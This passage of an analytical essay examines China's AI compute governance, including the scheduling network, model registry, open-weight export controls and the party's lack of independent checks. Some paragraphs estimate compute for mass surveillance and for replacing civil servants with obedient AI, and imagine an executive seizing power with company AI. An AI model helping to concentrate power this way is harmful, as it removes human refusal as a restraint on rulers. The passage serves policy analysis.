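This competition also produced more data centres than were needed. In July 2025 Reuters reported that data centres were using perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity, and that the government wanted a national platform partly to sell the surplus. Demand has grown so much since then that the figure may be out of date. Still, the report suggests that the network began at least partly as a way to use excess capacity left by a building boom. A government gains little leverage from rationing computing capacity when there is a surplus.

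The largest technology companies also have their own chips, so they do not need a public scheduling platform to train a model. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan over three years on cloud computing and AI infrastructure. Chinese companies have also rented chips in South-East Asia. Officials can still influence these companies through permits, electricity and rules on imported chips.

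Once a model's weights are openly released, the state cannot control the copies people download. Downloads of Chinese open models had passed 10 billion by July 2026, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), though that total must include many repeat downloads. Nor can the party keep its censorship in those copies. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions about Tiananmen Square and published the retrained model.

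In October 2026 the government sought more control over future releases. It proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. A week later, state media announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain exportable and that it would simplify the procedure for open-source releases. According to UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*, state media also said officials had consulted leading companies and adopted some of their suggestions.

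The proposal could affect misuse far beyond China, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. If the Chinese government could hold back a model that gave real help with a biological weapon, it would have a power that California's law does not provide. It could also use the same procedure to hold back a model for commercial or political reasons.

### What compute could add to the party's power

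Officials can use the registry to learn about AI services and justify inspecting them, and the network to influence the price and location of compute. They could combine the two by denying cheap compute to a company whose chatbot had embarrassed them. There is no public evidence that they have done so, and they could simply remove the chatbot instead.

Surveillance does not depend on the network either. Reading 1,000 tokens a day from each of 50 million people would take about 120 H100s, so doing the same for China's 1.4 billion people would take about 3,400, or less than 0.2 per cent of the country's official computing total. The security services could fit them into one large data centre. Governments have had enough compute for this kind of monitoring for years, so the main limits are access to people's messages and the restraint of officials.

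Replacing those officials would take far more compute. China had about 7.2 million civil servants at the end of 2015, the last year for which a count is widely available. At four jobs per chip, the assumption used earlier for the American government, replacing them would require 1.8 million H100s. That was about 80 per cent of the country's AI compute in June 2026, but the share would fall to about 30 per cent by June 2027 if compute continued to grow at the same rate. The power to schedule chips across the whole country could be decisive for a replacement on this scale, because no single ministry owns that many.

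Replacing people who can refuse orders with AI systems would remove one of the few restraints on the leadership. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the army's best units, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The army found other commanders, and Xu went to prison. But a ruler has to worry that the next refusal will spread, and reliably obedient AI systems would end that worry. This is an inference from what the network could one day supply, as the published plans are about industry, electricity costs and innovation.

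### Private firms restrained, the party unchecked

China can restrain private technology companies. In July 2021, the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after the company listed its shares in New York against the regulator's wishes. A year later, the CAC fined Didi 8 billion yuan for breaking data and security laws, about 80,000 times the largest fine allowed under the 2022 algorithm rules. A state-backed fund also owns 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gives it a seat on the board. If a Chinese executive planned to seize power with the company's AI, the state could quickly take over the company.

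Yet neither system would be likely to expose the plan. The generative AI rules do not cover internal use, and a scheduling platform would not show what an executive did with 2 per cent of the company's own chips. The party relies instead on its members inside the company, its security services and companies' fear of being punished as Didi was. China therefore offers strong evidence that a state can check private power, though the evidence that it does so through compute oversight is rather weak.

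The same tools do not restrain the party, largely because no independent court can rule against it. A company can sue a government agency under a 1989 law, but the courts work under the party's leadership. In 2017 the head of the supreme court, Zhou Qiang, publicly told judges to resist the idea of judicial independence. When the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its limits on surveillance, the company got a court to block one of the two orders against it within about a month. A Chinese developer that wanted similar limits could not expect a judge to side with it against the leadership.

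Public reporting covers companies but not the state. Anyone can look up a chatbot's filing number, but the 2022 rules do not require officials to publish what they do with the confidential part of a filing. A ministry that uses a model internally, such as to read citizens' complaints, does not have to file it as a public service. The government publishes compute totals but does not seem to publish who asked the scheduling platforms for chips or who was refused. Journalists cannot easily fill these gaps because the regulator that runs the registry also censors the internet.

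Dividing the work among agencies does not create a check, because they all answer to the same leaders. The industry ministry and the planning authorities run most of the computing network, while the CAC runs the registry. But the CAC is the office of a party commission chaired by Xi Jinping. It helped approve the eight hubs, and the *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that it had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. The party can therefore see which services exist, influence which chips they run on and decide what counts as a security risk, without having to persuade anyone outside the party.

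The party investigates its own officials, and its discipline commission might well catch a mayor who gave compute vouchers to a relative. But the commission reports to the leadership and cannot protect anyone from it. The leadership's power also predates both systems in their current form. The legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, four years before the algorithm rules and the eight hubs. More detailed compute records would not reverse that unless someone outside the party, such as an independent court or an opposition with seats in the legislature, could read them and act on them. Otherwise, the records would mainly give the leadership more information about everyone else.
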